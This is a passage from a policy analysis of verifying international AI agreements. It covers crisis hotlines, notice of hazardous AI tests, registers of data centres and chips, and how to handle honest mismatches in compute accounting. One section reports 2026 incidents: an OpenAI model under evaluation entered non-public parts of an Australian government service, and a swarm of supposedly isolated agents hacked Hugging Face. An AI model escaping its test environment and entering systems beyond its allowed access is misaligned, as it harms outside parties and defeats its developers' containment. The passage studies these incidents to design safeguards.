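One argument against combining training notices with incident reports is that officials quarrelling over a missing notice may be slower to contact each other about an accident. Karson and Koh also want a channel without enforceable commitments, whereas a late training notice might itself break an agreement. The same offices could handle both, but with separate forms and a rule against suspending incident reports over a training dispute.

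### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China already have direct lines, but these have a poor record. American officials tried the Beijing–Washington hotline after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island in 2001. Karson and Koh report that nobody answered either time. The separate Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice to arrange a call, which is far too slow for a fast-moving cyberattack. It carried no calls when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. China did not formally suspend the link, but it cancelled several related military talks in protest, which made the link practically unusable. The refusal during the balloon dispute of 2023 followed the same pattern.

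These failures don't seem to have been technical. A common explanation is that Chinese officials won't take a call in a crisis until the leadership has decided what they may say. Another is that Beijing withholds contact to show displeasure. Either practice would affect an AI channel too, however good its equipment.

Contacts between the American and Chinese militaries have sometimes worked. General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, told Congress that he called his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 because intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. Milley assured him that none was coming. No incident had occurred when he called, so the Chinese general committed himself to very little by answering.

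This is mildly encouraging for advance notices. A notice is a written message in an agreed format, so the receiving officer doesn't have to improvise a reply or ask permission to listen, and it can be sent even during a dispute. China has sent notices of its own missile tests without any agreement requiring it to, though critics found the latest one late and incomplete. If a rival asked a follow-up question, the old problem would return, because somebody would have to answer it. The agreement could allow, say, five days for a written answer. That would give officials time to consult their leaders and still be quick enough for most training runs.

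### Do hazardous tests need notice too?

In 2026, AI systems being tested broke into computers that had nothing to do with the tests. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes health insurance statistics, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. In July, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Lim and Kok. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and described the agents as supposedly isolated.

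The victims were an American company and the government of an American ally. If the June model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers, officials in Beijing might have taken it for an American intelligence operation, and an explanation from Washington a week later would have sounded like an excuse. An explanation filed before the test would be more credible. It could also help when the developer has not yet noticed that anything went wrong and so cannot report it through an incident channel.

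Missile-test notices are a poor template for notices of AI training runs. An air force can say where its missile should land, but a developer cannot name the systems its model might enter, because it expects the model to stay inside the test environment. Leading developers also test their models constantly. If they announced every test, the other side would receive thousands of messages, and almost any intrusion would coincide with several announced tests.

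A hostile state could exploit the notice system by announcing a month of "hazardous testing", breaking into a rival's networks on purpose, and blaming a runaway model. The agreement would therefore have to state that a notice does not excuse an intrusion, and that the sender must still stop it, help repair the damage and hand over records.

It seems best for governments to require notice only of tests in which a highly capable model attempts cyberattacks with its usual safeguards off, even if the developer believes the test is sealed off. A rule that exempted sealed tests would not have helped with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The notice needs to include only the developer, the dates, the general kind of test and a contact who can stop the test at any hour. It should leave out the methods and the weaknesses under study, which would help an attacker. Competitors could still learn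 from the notice that the developer has a model worth testing in this way, so some governments may prefer a standing contact list and a promise to report any escape within hours.

The two kinds of message would leave some events unreported. The Australian case probably would not have met the IAPS definition of an incident, because it didn't call for an urgent large-scale response. Yet a suspicious rival might misread an unexplained intrusion into a government computer. For intrusions across a border, a better test for sending an alert would be whether the other government could reasonably mistake the event for an attack, whatever the damage.

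Companies would have to supply most of this information, but they have no announced role in the American–Chinese channel. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the lack of private-sector involvement is an important gap. The gap is especially serious for hazardous tests, because the first person to learn that a model has escaped will usually be an engineer at the company or a stranger whose computers it has entered. Unless the engineer knows which official to call, the stranger's government may hear about the escape first and decide for itself what happened.

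## What would a register of declared data centres contain, and what would it give away?

A rival can check a notice of a training run much more easily if it already knows what machines are at the site. A register would supply that information by listing every large data centre, whether or not anyone is training a model there. The American order of 2023 required companies to report little more than the location and total computing power of their biggest clusters. Rivals would want more detail, and much of it would also help someone plan an attack.

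### What an entry would contain

The entry for the 200-megawatt site in the satellite photograph might look like this:

| Field | Example | Update needed when |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Coordinates and a plan of the buildings | The owner adds or closes a building |
| Owner | The company that owns the building, and the owner of the chips if different | Either one sells |
| Operator | The company that runs the machines | Another company takes over |
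| Chips | 140,000 H100s | Chips leave the site or new ones arrive |
| Power capacity | 200 megawatts from the grid, 20 from generators | Capacity grows by more than 10 per cent |
| Network links | A fast cable to a second site 30 kilometres away | The operator adds or upgrades a link |

The network field is easy to overlook, but a violator would need a fast link to split a large run efficiently between two sites.

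Operators often replace faulty chips, and they needn't report swapping one H100 for another. But a general margin for error of, say, 5 per cent would be too large. Five per cent of 140,000 chips is 7,000, and 7,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement bans training, in just over three days. Owners should therefore report every shipment of working chips out of a site.

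### Counting buildings or counting chips

A register of data centres fails if a state hides one. Some researchers would therefore keep a chip-owner directory, which lists every advanced chip by serial number and updates the owner's name after each sale. If a company has bought 10,000 chips and can't show where they are, inspectors have something to investigate even if nobody has found the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also favours tracking chips over searching for secret sites. Covert data centres may be hard to detect, whereas only a few companies make the chips.

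*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes such a directory part of a larger scheme. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and monitor compliance, as the IAEA does for nuclear power. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to states that met those standards. Chip makers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer, and Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start with. If chips went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible.

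Auditors would check the directory through random visits. If 1 per cent of the chips at a site are missing, an auditor who looks for 300 randomly chosen serial numbers has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. At the 200-megawatt site, though, 1 per cent is 1,400 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about 17 days. To catch smaller diversions, auditors would have to check many more chips.

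The scheme is less helpful between rivals. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China, and none of the six companies is Chinese, so the directory would miss chips that Chinese firms make for themselves. Large numbers of chips would also already be in use when the directory began. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that states report these chips themselves and that inspectors then count them and install cameras to make sure none are removed.

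A third approach, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, is to move most AI chips into a few declared sites. A small staff of inspectors could then watch nearly everything. This register is the easiest to check, but an attacker would also need to destroy fewer buildings.

Using a directory and a register together would be better than using either alone. Suppose the directory shows that a country has received a million H100-equivalents, and its declared sites hold 960,000. The missing 40,000 might be in a secret data centre, but they might also be in warehouses, in scrapyards, or in 2,500 exempt clusters of 16 chips each. The gap would be reason to ask the country where the chips are, but not yet to accuse it of hiding them.

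### Who declares a rented site?

Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data centre in Malaysia, an American company operates it, and a Chinese company rents most of the chips. Malaysia can claim authority because the data centre is on its territory. The United States and China can claim authority over their own companies, even abroad. All three governments might enter the data centre in the register, or each might leave it to the others.

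Foreign companies operate many data centres. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, worth about $360 billion, based on public information. American companies operate 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent by investment value, and 56 per cent by value among projects with reported AI uses. Companies from the host country operate 11 per cent by value, and Chinese companies 5 per cent. For another 36 per cent by value, the researchers could not identify an operator, in some cases perhaps because the project was still being planned.

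The United States also has about 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity within its borders. Richardson and colleagues therefore estimate that it could claim some authority over 76 per cent of global capacity (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). The estimate is rough because it uses spending as a measure of computing power, the data end in the third quarter of 2024, and China's projects are probably underreported. Even where the United States has a legal claim, its control depends on whether the company cooperates and whether the host government objects.

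If the operator's government made the declaration, the US government would be declaring about half of the other countries' computing capacity by value. Many of those countries built data centres at home to avoid depending on foreigners. A host government could make the declaration instead, but it may not know what chips are inside a data centre that an American company runs.

The best solution is probably a single entry with divided responsibility. Malaysia would declare the site's location, owner and power supply. The United States would confirm the chips and network links, because it can demand records from the operator. China would give notice of any large training run by the Chinese company. The site should have one reference number, because if Malaysia and the United States each declared the same 40,000 chips, a hostile government could count 80,000 and ask where the other 40,000 were.

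The register could name only the customers that rent enough chips to exceed the agreement's training limit within, say, three months. It should not list every customer, because customers change often and their names are commercially sensitive.

### What outsiders can check

An agreement could require owners to produce logs of how they have used their machines, as an article in War on the Rocks suggests. Outsiders can check some of the register without the owner's help. Epoch AI, for example, estimates the capacity of large American sites from building permits, company statements and satellite images of their cooling equipment.

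Outsiders have already used thermal imaging to catch one mistaken account of a data centre. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American advocacy group, photographed 35 gas turbines at xAI's site in Memphis. The mayor said that only 15 were running, but the group's thermal images showed 33 giving off heat.

Power records allow a similar test. A site with 50,000 H100s should draw about 70 megawatts. If the electricity company's records show an average of 120 megawatts, the operator may have undeclared chips or share the building with another business. The declared count may also be right but the declared type wrong, if the chips are a newer model that draws more power.

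Public databases are good for finding sites missing from a register, but they contain much less information about what is inside them. Richardson and colleagues could not find the number of chips for most of the projects in their study.

All these methods work poorly for medium-sized sites. Ten thousand H100s could exceed the draft agreement's limit within days, but they draw only about 14 megawatts, which is not unusual for a factory. If a state put them inside an existing industrial plant, satellite pictures would show an ordinary roof, and the extra power use would not stand out in national electricity statistics. Network cables are underground, and the type of chip can't be seen from outside.

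The tests are also uneven between countries. An American data centre leaves a public record of planning applications, lawsuits and local news stories, while a Chinese military one might leave almost none. China could therefore find more discrepancies in an honest American entry than the United States could in a false Chinese one.

### A list of targets

The strongest objection to a register is that it would show an enemy where to strike. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rival states to threaten to sabotage one another's data centres, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, bombs, to deter any bid for AI dominance. The earlier version of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would allow such attacks as a last resort, and a government that signed it would also have to disclose the locations of its data centres.

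Nuclear history supports the worry. Iran declared its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz to the IAEA in 2003. The Stuxnet computer virus, reportedly created by Israel and the United States, damaged the plant in 2010, and an explosion cut its power in 2021, according to Mehmood (2024) in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*. Israeli and American aircraft bombed the plant in June 2025.

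Declaring Natanz did not give away its location, because an Iranian opposition group had already made it public in 2002. Declaring a 200-megawatt data centre would not give away its location either, because any major power can find one for itself. The more dangerous fields in the register are those that can't be learned from satellite images. Network links show which two sites work together, so an attacker might stop both by disabling one. The power field might reveal that a site has no generators and depends on a single substation.

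A rival could also add up the register's entries to learn how much computing power a country has, how fast that capacity is growing, and how much of it depends on imported chips. A weak country may fear this more than a strong one, because it would find it harder to bluff about its strength.

### Coe and Vaynman's argument

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, turn this objection into a general theory. With enough access, inspectors could detect any cheating, so the fear of cheating, which states often blame for failed arms talks, can't by itself explain the failures. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse the access because inspectors would also learn things that would help the inspectors' own country win a war.

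In their model, one state might secretly arm and the other watches. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first state will keep its promise if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, G is what the state would gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. τ is the chance that the other side detects the effort before it succeeds, and S is the benefit of the agreement, which the state loses if caught. λ appears on the left because a successful effort also comes to light.

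If S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and λ is 10 per cent, the watching state needs to detect at least a third of secret efforts, rising to seven-eighths if λ doubles to 20 per cent. A state that could finish a forbidden training run within three months would have a high λ, so an AI agreement would probably need a lot of openness.

Openness also has an upper limit, beyond which the watching state has learned so much that it would do better to attack or start its own arms race than to keep the agreement. If that limit is a detection rate of 50 per cent, an agreement is possible in the first case but not in the second. Coe and Vaynman find that without this danger the two states could always reach an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat.

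Coe and Vaynman support the theory with historical cases. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because it feared exposing their weaknesses. The great powers did manage to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections, although by 1996 it had suspended its weapons programmes. The two argue that this obstruction, which helped make Iraq look guilty, was self-defence, because Iraq expected the United States to use what inspectors saw to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

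According to the theory, states find it harder to agree when the forbidden activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work, or when inspectors would come across other secrets at the same site. AI training in a data centre is quick and looks like civilian work. A commercial site in a country with a free press may hold few military secrets but holds many commercial ones. A site that also serves an intelligence agency is a much harder case. So states might accept a register of large commercial sites even if they would not accept full access to every site.

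Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that the watching state may miss a violation but will never see one that isn't there. Real rivals can misread or misuse a detailed register, so openness probably does more harm than they calculate, at least to an honest state with a hostile rival.

Politics can also change how much risk a government will accept. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make rivals more willing to sign an agreement. Rivals that expected deception may then take a chance on one with intensive verification.

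### India and Pakistan exchange their lists

One answer to the objection is to combine the list with a promise not to attack anything on it. India and Pakistan have done this for decades. Their officials exchange lists of their countries' nuclear installations every New Year's Day, simultaneously in both capitals. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs recorded the 1 January 2026 exchange in *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2026), and it was the 35th in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026).

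The agreement grew out of fear of attacks on nuclear sites. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor, and over the next few years Pakistan received intelligence reports that India might do the same to Pakistan's enrichment plants. According to Mehmood, Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart in Vienna in 1983 that Pakistan would respond by attacking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. In December 1985 the two countries' leaders publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and their governments signed the promise as a formal agreement three years later.

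*Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024) reprints the agreement, which has only three articles. In the first, each side promises not to take part, "directly or indirectly", in any action aimed at damaging the other's nuclear installations. These include reactors, enrichment plants and stores of radioactive material, with no exception for military sites. The second requires each side to give the latitude and longitude of its installations every 1 January, "and whenever there is any change". The third deals with ratification.

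The lists do not have to include a site's purpose, output or contents, and there are no inspections. During the negotiations, Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts, but India worried that Pakistan would use it to introduce inspections. Akhtar and Neog write that the countries exchange the coordinates of "at least a set" of their facilities, a careful phrase that allows for facilities not on the lists.

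Critics have argued that the lists could help an aggressor plan a surprise attack. Mehmood concluded that the agreement does not make either side dangerously vulnerable. That seems right, since disclosing a site's location reveals little to a neighbour with its own satellites, and both countries could retaliate. He also credits the agreement with letting both armies guard their nuclear sites with fewer defences.

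The agreement had its hardest recent test in May 2025, when India struck Pakistani air and missile bases. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute judged that these bases were likely to have nuclear-related roles, according to Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026). The lists are secret, so outsiders don't know whether any of the bases were on them. The two governments still exchanged lists as usual less than eight months later.

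AI powers could copy India and Pakistan's promise not to attack each other's nuclear sites, but they would have less reason to keep it. An attack on a reactor might spread radiation across the border, while an attack on a data centre would mostly destroy equipment. A saboteur would also be more likely to use a computer virus than a bomb, and might never be identified. Mehmood wants India and Pakistan to add an explicit ban on cyberattacks, and a promise about data centres would need one from the start.

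India and Pakistan also don't use their lists to verify anything, so there is little in them to dispute, whereas an AI register would exist to be checked. A promise not to attack declared sites would give states a good reason to declare them, since hidden sites would have no protection. But it would also protect a violator that declared a site and then used it for forbidden training. The promise would therefore have to end if the owner refused an inspection, and a hostile state might then demand access that no owner could accept.

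### A sealed list that opens one site at a time

A state could also hand over the whole list at once in a form that its rival can't yet read. Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed such a scheme for North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2018). The United States wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear and missile sites, but North Korea had reason to fear that the declaration would become a target list if talks failed.

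The method relies on digital fingerprints, like the one that could prove when a government wrote a notice. It works as follows:

1. North Korea lays a grid over its map, with points about 1.9 kilometres apart north to south and 1.4 kilometres east to west. There are 151,200 points.
2. For every point, it writes an entry that either describes a site or records that nothing is there. It adds a random number of its own to prevent guessing, and one from the other side to prove that the entry is recent.
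3. It calculates a fingerprint of each entry, then joins the fingerprints in pairs and calculates a fingerprint of each pair. It repeats this 18 times in all, until a single fingerprint remains.
4. It gives the United States that last fingerprint, which is short enough to write on a slip of paper. Changing any entry afterwards would change it.
5. When the talks have advanced far enough, North Korea opens one entry. It supplies the text and the 18 other fingerprints needed to recalculate the final one. If the result matches the slip of paper, the entry was on the original list. The other entries stay hidden.
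6. Inspectors visit the site and compare it with the entry.

With only four points, A, B, C and D, opening C would require the text of C, the fingerprint of D, and the joint fingerprint of A and B. The United States would learn nothing about what is at the other three.

If the United States suspects an undeclared site, it can name the coordinates, and North Korea must open the sealed entry for that point. If the entry lists the site, both sides can wait for a normal inspection. If it is empty, a special inspection follows. This would have exposed Syria's late additions to its declaration, because Syria could not have added sites to a list that was already sealed.

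Each successful inspection also makes the unopened entries more believable, but how much depends on who chooses which entries to open. Suppose 20 of 200 declared sites have false entries. If the United States picks 20 sites at random, it has about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry, but if North Korea picks, it can leave all the false ones until last. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that random choice would be more convincing, and that North Korea might prefer to set the order itself.

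North Korea never tried the method, and its talks with the United States collapsed in 2019. The method would need some changes for data centres. Each entry in Philippe and colleagues' method has two layers, so a state can reveal a site's type and location while keeping its inventory sealed. There is little point in hiding the locations of large data centres, so an AI register could open the first layer for every site on the first day. Exact chip counts and network links could stay in the second layer until an inspection. The first layer would also have to include the chip type and a rough range for the total number of chips, or rivals couldn't check notices of training runs.

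A bigger difficulty is that chips move. The North Korean plan assumes a freeze, in which nobody transfers weapons between sites, whereas a busy data centre receives new equipment every month. The owner would have to reseal its entry after each delivery and show that the new version was a legitimate update of the old one. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes tools for a similar problem, including zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that an update obeys a treaty's rules without revealing the update itself. For chips, such a proof might show that every unit that left one site arrived at another, but it would not show that the operator's original count was correct.

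If the declaring state opens a sealed register's entries only to the rival, neutral governments can't check them, just as they can't check a notice sent to the rival alone. It could also open them to a few neutral governments, but then more people would know where its chips are.

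## How could an honest mismatch be kept from becoming an accusation?

Even a state that fills in every notice and register entry truthfully will produce figures that don't match what others measure. Suppose a declared site has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, and trains a model for 90 days. At 30 per cent utilisation the chips perform about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and at 45 per cent about 3.5 × 10^26. Both rates are ordinary for large training runs, yet the two totals differ by more than a whole run of 10^26 FLOP. A rival that assumes the wrong rate could therefore wrongly conclude that an innocent site had carried out a huge secret run. States can't prevent such mismatches, so they need to agree beforehand how big a gap should worry them and what they will do about it.

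### Where honest figures go wrong

Utilisation is probably the largest source of error. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, it can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and how well engineers have written the code. The time of day also has a slight effect, and training speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent over the day when Meta trained Llama 3.

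Developers also have chips repeat some calculations, because recalculating an intermediate result can be quicker than fetching it from memory. The European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives a common rule of thumb for language models: for each piece of text, training takes about 6 operations per internal number in the model. If the chips recalculate every intermediate result, they perform about 8. An engineer working from the model's design might honestly declare 3 × 10^26 FLOP, while a perfect meter on the chips would show 4 × 10^26.

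The Commission doesn't require companies to count these repeats, safety tests, or the training of helper models that score answers. If a company uses AI to generate 100 training examples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100, but if the experiment fails and the company discards the results, it need not count any of it. These rules make sense for a regulator who wants to know what went into a model, but the uncounted work still uses power.

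Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) write in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's research centre, that developers now update models so often that it is hard to tell a new model from a modified one. Two governments could therefore agree on every operation a site performed and still disagree about how many belonged to one training run.

Crashes add to the confusion because each one destroys the work done since the last saved copy, and the chips have to redo it. If a run stops nine times a day, as Llama 3's did, and each stop loses 20 minutes, the site loses three hours a day. The developer may leave the lost work out of its total, but the electricity bill still includes it.

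Chip counts go wrong in simpler ways. A few hundred chips may be broken, or on a lorry between two sites that both list them. Rented chips have two sets of records. If a customer rents 20,000 chips for 30 days but trains on them for only 22, the cloud company and the customer will correctly report different amounts of use.

Many of these errors make a site look busier than its declaration, as a hidden training run would. Inspectors should therefore measure the usual excess at sites they have examined closely, and subtract it before deciding whether a gap is suspicious.

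### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades, because nobody can measure plutonium perfectly as it moves through pipes and tanks. In its glossary of inspection terms, the IAEA (2022) calls the gap between the books and the measured stock "material unaccounted for". Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 2,000, ships 1,900 and measures 592 at the end:

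material unaccounted for = (500 + 2,000 − 1,900) − 592 = 8 kilograms

The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1 per cent at plants that separate plutonium. Here that would be about 20 kilograms, so a gap of 8 kilograms is unremarkable. But the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb.

Inspectors set an alarm limit, usually two or three times the measurement uncertainty. If the uncertainty is 20 kilograms, a limit of 40 kilograms in either direction gives an honest plant about a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each year. A limit of 60 reduces that chance to 0.3 per cent, but it also makes theft harder to detect. A theft of 60 kilograms would trigger an alarm 84 per cent of the time under the lower limit and only half the time under the higher one. A theft of 8 kilograms would trigger an alarm only about 6 per cent of the time even under the lower limit, compared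 with about 5 per cent when nothing is missing. The IAEA therefore also uses cameras and seals.

The IAEA chooses the false alarm rate before it runs the test, and generally keeps it low, for example 1 per cent. AI inspectors should do the same, because a hostile state that could choose the limit on mismatches after seeing the figures could pick one that its rival had exceeded.

The IAEA treats countable items differently from bulk material. At a site that handles only whole items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the gap between the records and the count should be zero, and inspectors investigate any discrepancy. A data centre needs both methods. Chips are items with serial numbers, so an owner should be able to explain each missing one. Computation has to be measured, more like plutonium in a pipe, but the measurements are much less accurate. An uncertainty of 20 per cent would be closer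 to what the IAEA expects for stored nuclear waste (25 per cent) than for a uranium enrichment plant (0.2 per cent).

### Fifteen false alarms a year

Suppose an AI agreement covers 300 honest sites, and inspectors test each one once a year with a 5 per cent false alarm rate. They will get 15 false alarms a year on average. If governments announced each one, they would make more than one false accusation a month. Yearly tests would also be too slow to catch a three-month training run, but quarterly tests would produce 60 false alarms a year.

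Nuclear inspections take place on an even larger scale. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. If each place were tested once a year, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would produce at least 65 false alarms a year, and a rate of 1 per cent at least 13.

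A second test can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose there are also 6 violating sites, and each test catches 80 per cent of violations. If the two tests are independent, the results depend on how inspectors combine them:

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms a year | Violating sites caught, out of 6 | Chance of missing a violation | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
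| One test | 15 | 4.8 | 20% | 24% |
| Both tests must agree | 0.75 | 3.8 | 36% | 84% |
| Either test is enough | 29 | 5.8 | 4% | 16% |

Requiring both tests to agree makes an alarm much more believable, but it lets a violator escape if either test misses the violation. A reasonable compromise is to start a private inquiry after one alarm and tell other governments only after both. If a site fails only one test, inspectors could retest it the next quarter instead of clearing it.

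The tests also have to be independent. The IAEA distinguishes random errors, which shrink when inspectors repeat a measurement, from systematic errors, which don't. If inspectors have assumed the wrong utilisation for a certain chip, reading the same meter again will give the same 15 false alarms. The second test should use different evidence, such as interviews with staff. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue more generally in *Verification for International AI Governance* that every verification tool is imperfect, so inspectors often need to combine tools with different weaknesses.

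### Declared work and undeclared work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates searching for undeclared clusters and jobs from checking declared work. For declared work, inspectors must check whether it happened as described and whether it complied with the rules.

This division helps inspectors ask the right question. If a lorry-load of chips is missing, they would ask whether there is a secret cluster, and if a power reading is high, whether there is a secret job. A company may also describe its training perfectly and still have broken a rule, for example by training on forbidden biological data. Because a violator could do a little of each, the paper suggests setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit. That would catch more cheating but presumably also cause more false alarms.

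*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes "compute accounting" to detect secret jobs on declared chips. Inspectors add up the hours the chips were running and subtract the hours the declared work should have taken. The owner can leave some hours unexplained, as long as it shows that they are too few for a violation.

At the site with 100,000 chips, 90 days come to 216 million chip-hours. Suppose the company declares a run of 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and its true utilisation was 30 per cent. Careful inspectors don't want to be fooled by a company that pretends to be inefficient, so they assume 45 per cent. At that rate:

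chip-hours explained = 2.3 × 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 3,600 × 0.45) ≈ 144 million

The other 72 million hours, a third of the total, look unexplained. They would be enough for a secret run of nearly 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, although the company used them only because its code is slow.

To reduce this danger, the paper recommends that inspectors assume an efficiency that companies can achieve in practice, and help slow companies to reach it. That might work for an ally, but it is harder to imagine American engineers tuning a Chinese company's training code, or the company letting them. The paper acknowledges that such help would transfer technology. It might be better to rerun and time a short piece of the declared training on computers that both sides trust. A violator could pad its code with useless instructions to make it run slowly in the test, so inspectors would also have to examine the code.

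The paper describes two other methods. The first is to estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use and limit how many calculations a company may repeat. Banning repeats entirely would simplify the accounts but make training much less efficient. The second is to compare the site's power readings over time with the pattern expected from the declared work. Nobody yet knows whether a violator could finish the declared job in fewer hours while keeping the same pattern. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that power readings alone would be enough against a determined state, but suggests that temporary access to the code might help.

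None of these methods is precise enough to settle a dispute by itself, so the procedure for handling a mismatch matters about as much as the measurement.

### How wide should the tolerance be?

States could agree on a tolerance band, a range within which a gap counts as normal. They could copy the European Commission's 30 per cent margin and its rule that companies write down their assumptions. But 30 per cent of 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP is about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for 70 runs at the level that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would ban. A band that suits an agreement covering only the largest runs would make a stricter agreement almost unenforceable at big sites.

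A violator would keep its secret work within the margin allowed for honest error. The IAEA calls the nuclear version of this "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for), and it requires no false records. One defence is to add up a site's gaps over several periods. Random errors will partly cancel out, while a violator's gaps will mostly be in the same direction.

If 40 of a rival's sites each have a permitted gap of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a hostile accuser can add these up and announce that 2 × 10^27 FLOP have gone missing. The accuser might be right to be suspicious, because 40 independent errors should rarely all go in the same direction. But the sites may share an innocent systematic error, such as a wrong figure for one model of chip. The agreement should therefore set a separate limit for national totals, and inspectors should look for shared errors before they report that a state has exceeded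 it.

### Time to correct mistakes

States could have 30 days after a training run ends to correct their figures without penalty. This would avoid the problem with the UN resolution on Iraq, which discouraged corrections.

A violator could abuse corrections by declaring as little as possible, waiting to see what inspectors find, and then "correcting" only that, much as Syria did. The IAEA also warns that a violator can use unverified corrections to the accounts to make a gap whatever size it wants. Each correction should therefore come with records from the time of the run, and inspectors should be able to check those records against the digital fingerprint in the closing report.

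It would be fairer to let companies correct a figure without penalty even after an inspector has asked about it, because honest companies often find a mistake only when somebody asks. The correction would be recorded as having followed a question. One such entry would mean very little, but if a state only ever corrected what inspectors had already found, its record would begin to resemble Syria's.

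A hostile accuser could collect a rival's corrections and publish them as a list of confessed lies. The agreement can state that a correction is not an admission of guilt, though that alone won't stop a determined propagandist. Publishing the average number of corrections might help more, because neutral governments would be less suspicious of twelve corrections in a year if they knew the average was ten.

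### Asking in private first

A state or inspector that finds a mismatch should have to ask about it privately before making it public, as the OPCW does with chemical trade figures. The question should name a site, a date and a figure, and the state being asked might have ten days to reply.

An accuser could get around this by leaking the question, or by sending hundreds of questions and complaining about the ones that went unanswered. It could also demand a log that it knows the operator has deleted, and announce that its rival is hiding evidence. A limit on the number of questions would help prevent an accuser from sending too many to answer. The agreement should also list the records that operators must keep, and for how long, so that nobody can treat the absence of any other record as a refusal.

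A violator can use private talks to gain time. At 40 per cent utilisation, a site with 100,000 chips performs about 10^26 FLOP in 30 days, so an entire forbidden run could finish during three rounds of letters. The owner should have to preserve all its logs from the day it receives the question. If the suspected run is still going on, the deadline for answering should be a few days, and the state should not get a second extension.

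### More than two verdicts

If inspectors can choose only between "compliant" and "in violation", they will either excuse serious doubts or turn small ones into accusations. They could instead use grades such as "explained", "unexplained", "contradicted by evidence" and "violation", with a fixed response to each.

Responses to a mismatch could follow the graduated steps in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. A focused investigation might mean checking a larger random sample of the suspect site's work. This takes the owner time and money, which gives companies a reason to keep good records. If inspectors then needed more intrusive access, the first step under the paper's proposal would be to show the declaration to the company's own employees, who may know if it is false. Foreign inspectors would read the code only later.

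In an extreme case, the inspectors could demand that the site shut down during the investigation. A shutdown would end any violation on those chips, but if a chip-hour is worth $2, it would cost the owner of 100,000 chips $4.8 million a day. A hostile state would gladly impose that loss on a competitor. One government's suspicion should therefore not be enough to order a shutdown, and an accuser that abuses the procedure should be penalized.

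A hostile state could also quote the word "unexplained" as if it meant "guilty". Neutral governments would be less persuaded if the inspectors' yearly report listed all the unexplained gaps, including those at the accuser's own sites.

A patient violator would try to collect one "unexplained" after another without ever reaching a worse grade. The paper suggests partial penalties to deter this, but they would sometimes fall on innocent sites. If an honest site has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, it has about a 1 per cent chance of three or more in ten years, so among 300 honest sites three or four would have such a record through bad luck. Three alarms should therefore lead to a thorough inspection rather than a fine.

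### Who compares the figures?

This process would work better if a neutral technical secretariat compared the declarations with the measurements, so that rivals didn't have to judge each other. The secretariat would set the alarm limits in advance, send the private questions, run the second test and publish the totals. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a hypothetical international body that keeps registers of chips and data centres, while national intelligence agencies look for cheating and report it to that body.

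An accusing country could send the secretariat many vague tips, then call the inspectors incompetent or biased when they found nothing. It could also withhold its share of the budget. A record of how many of each country's tips proved correct would at least show neutral governments which accusers to take seriously.

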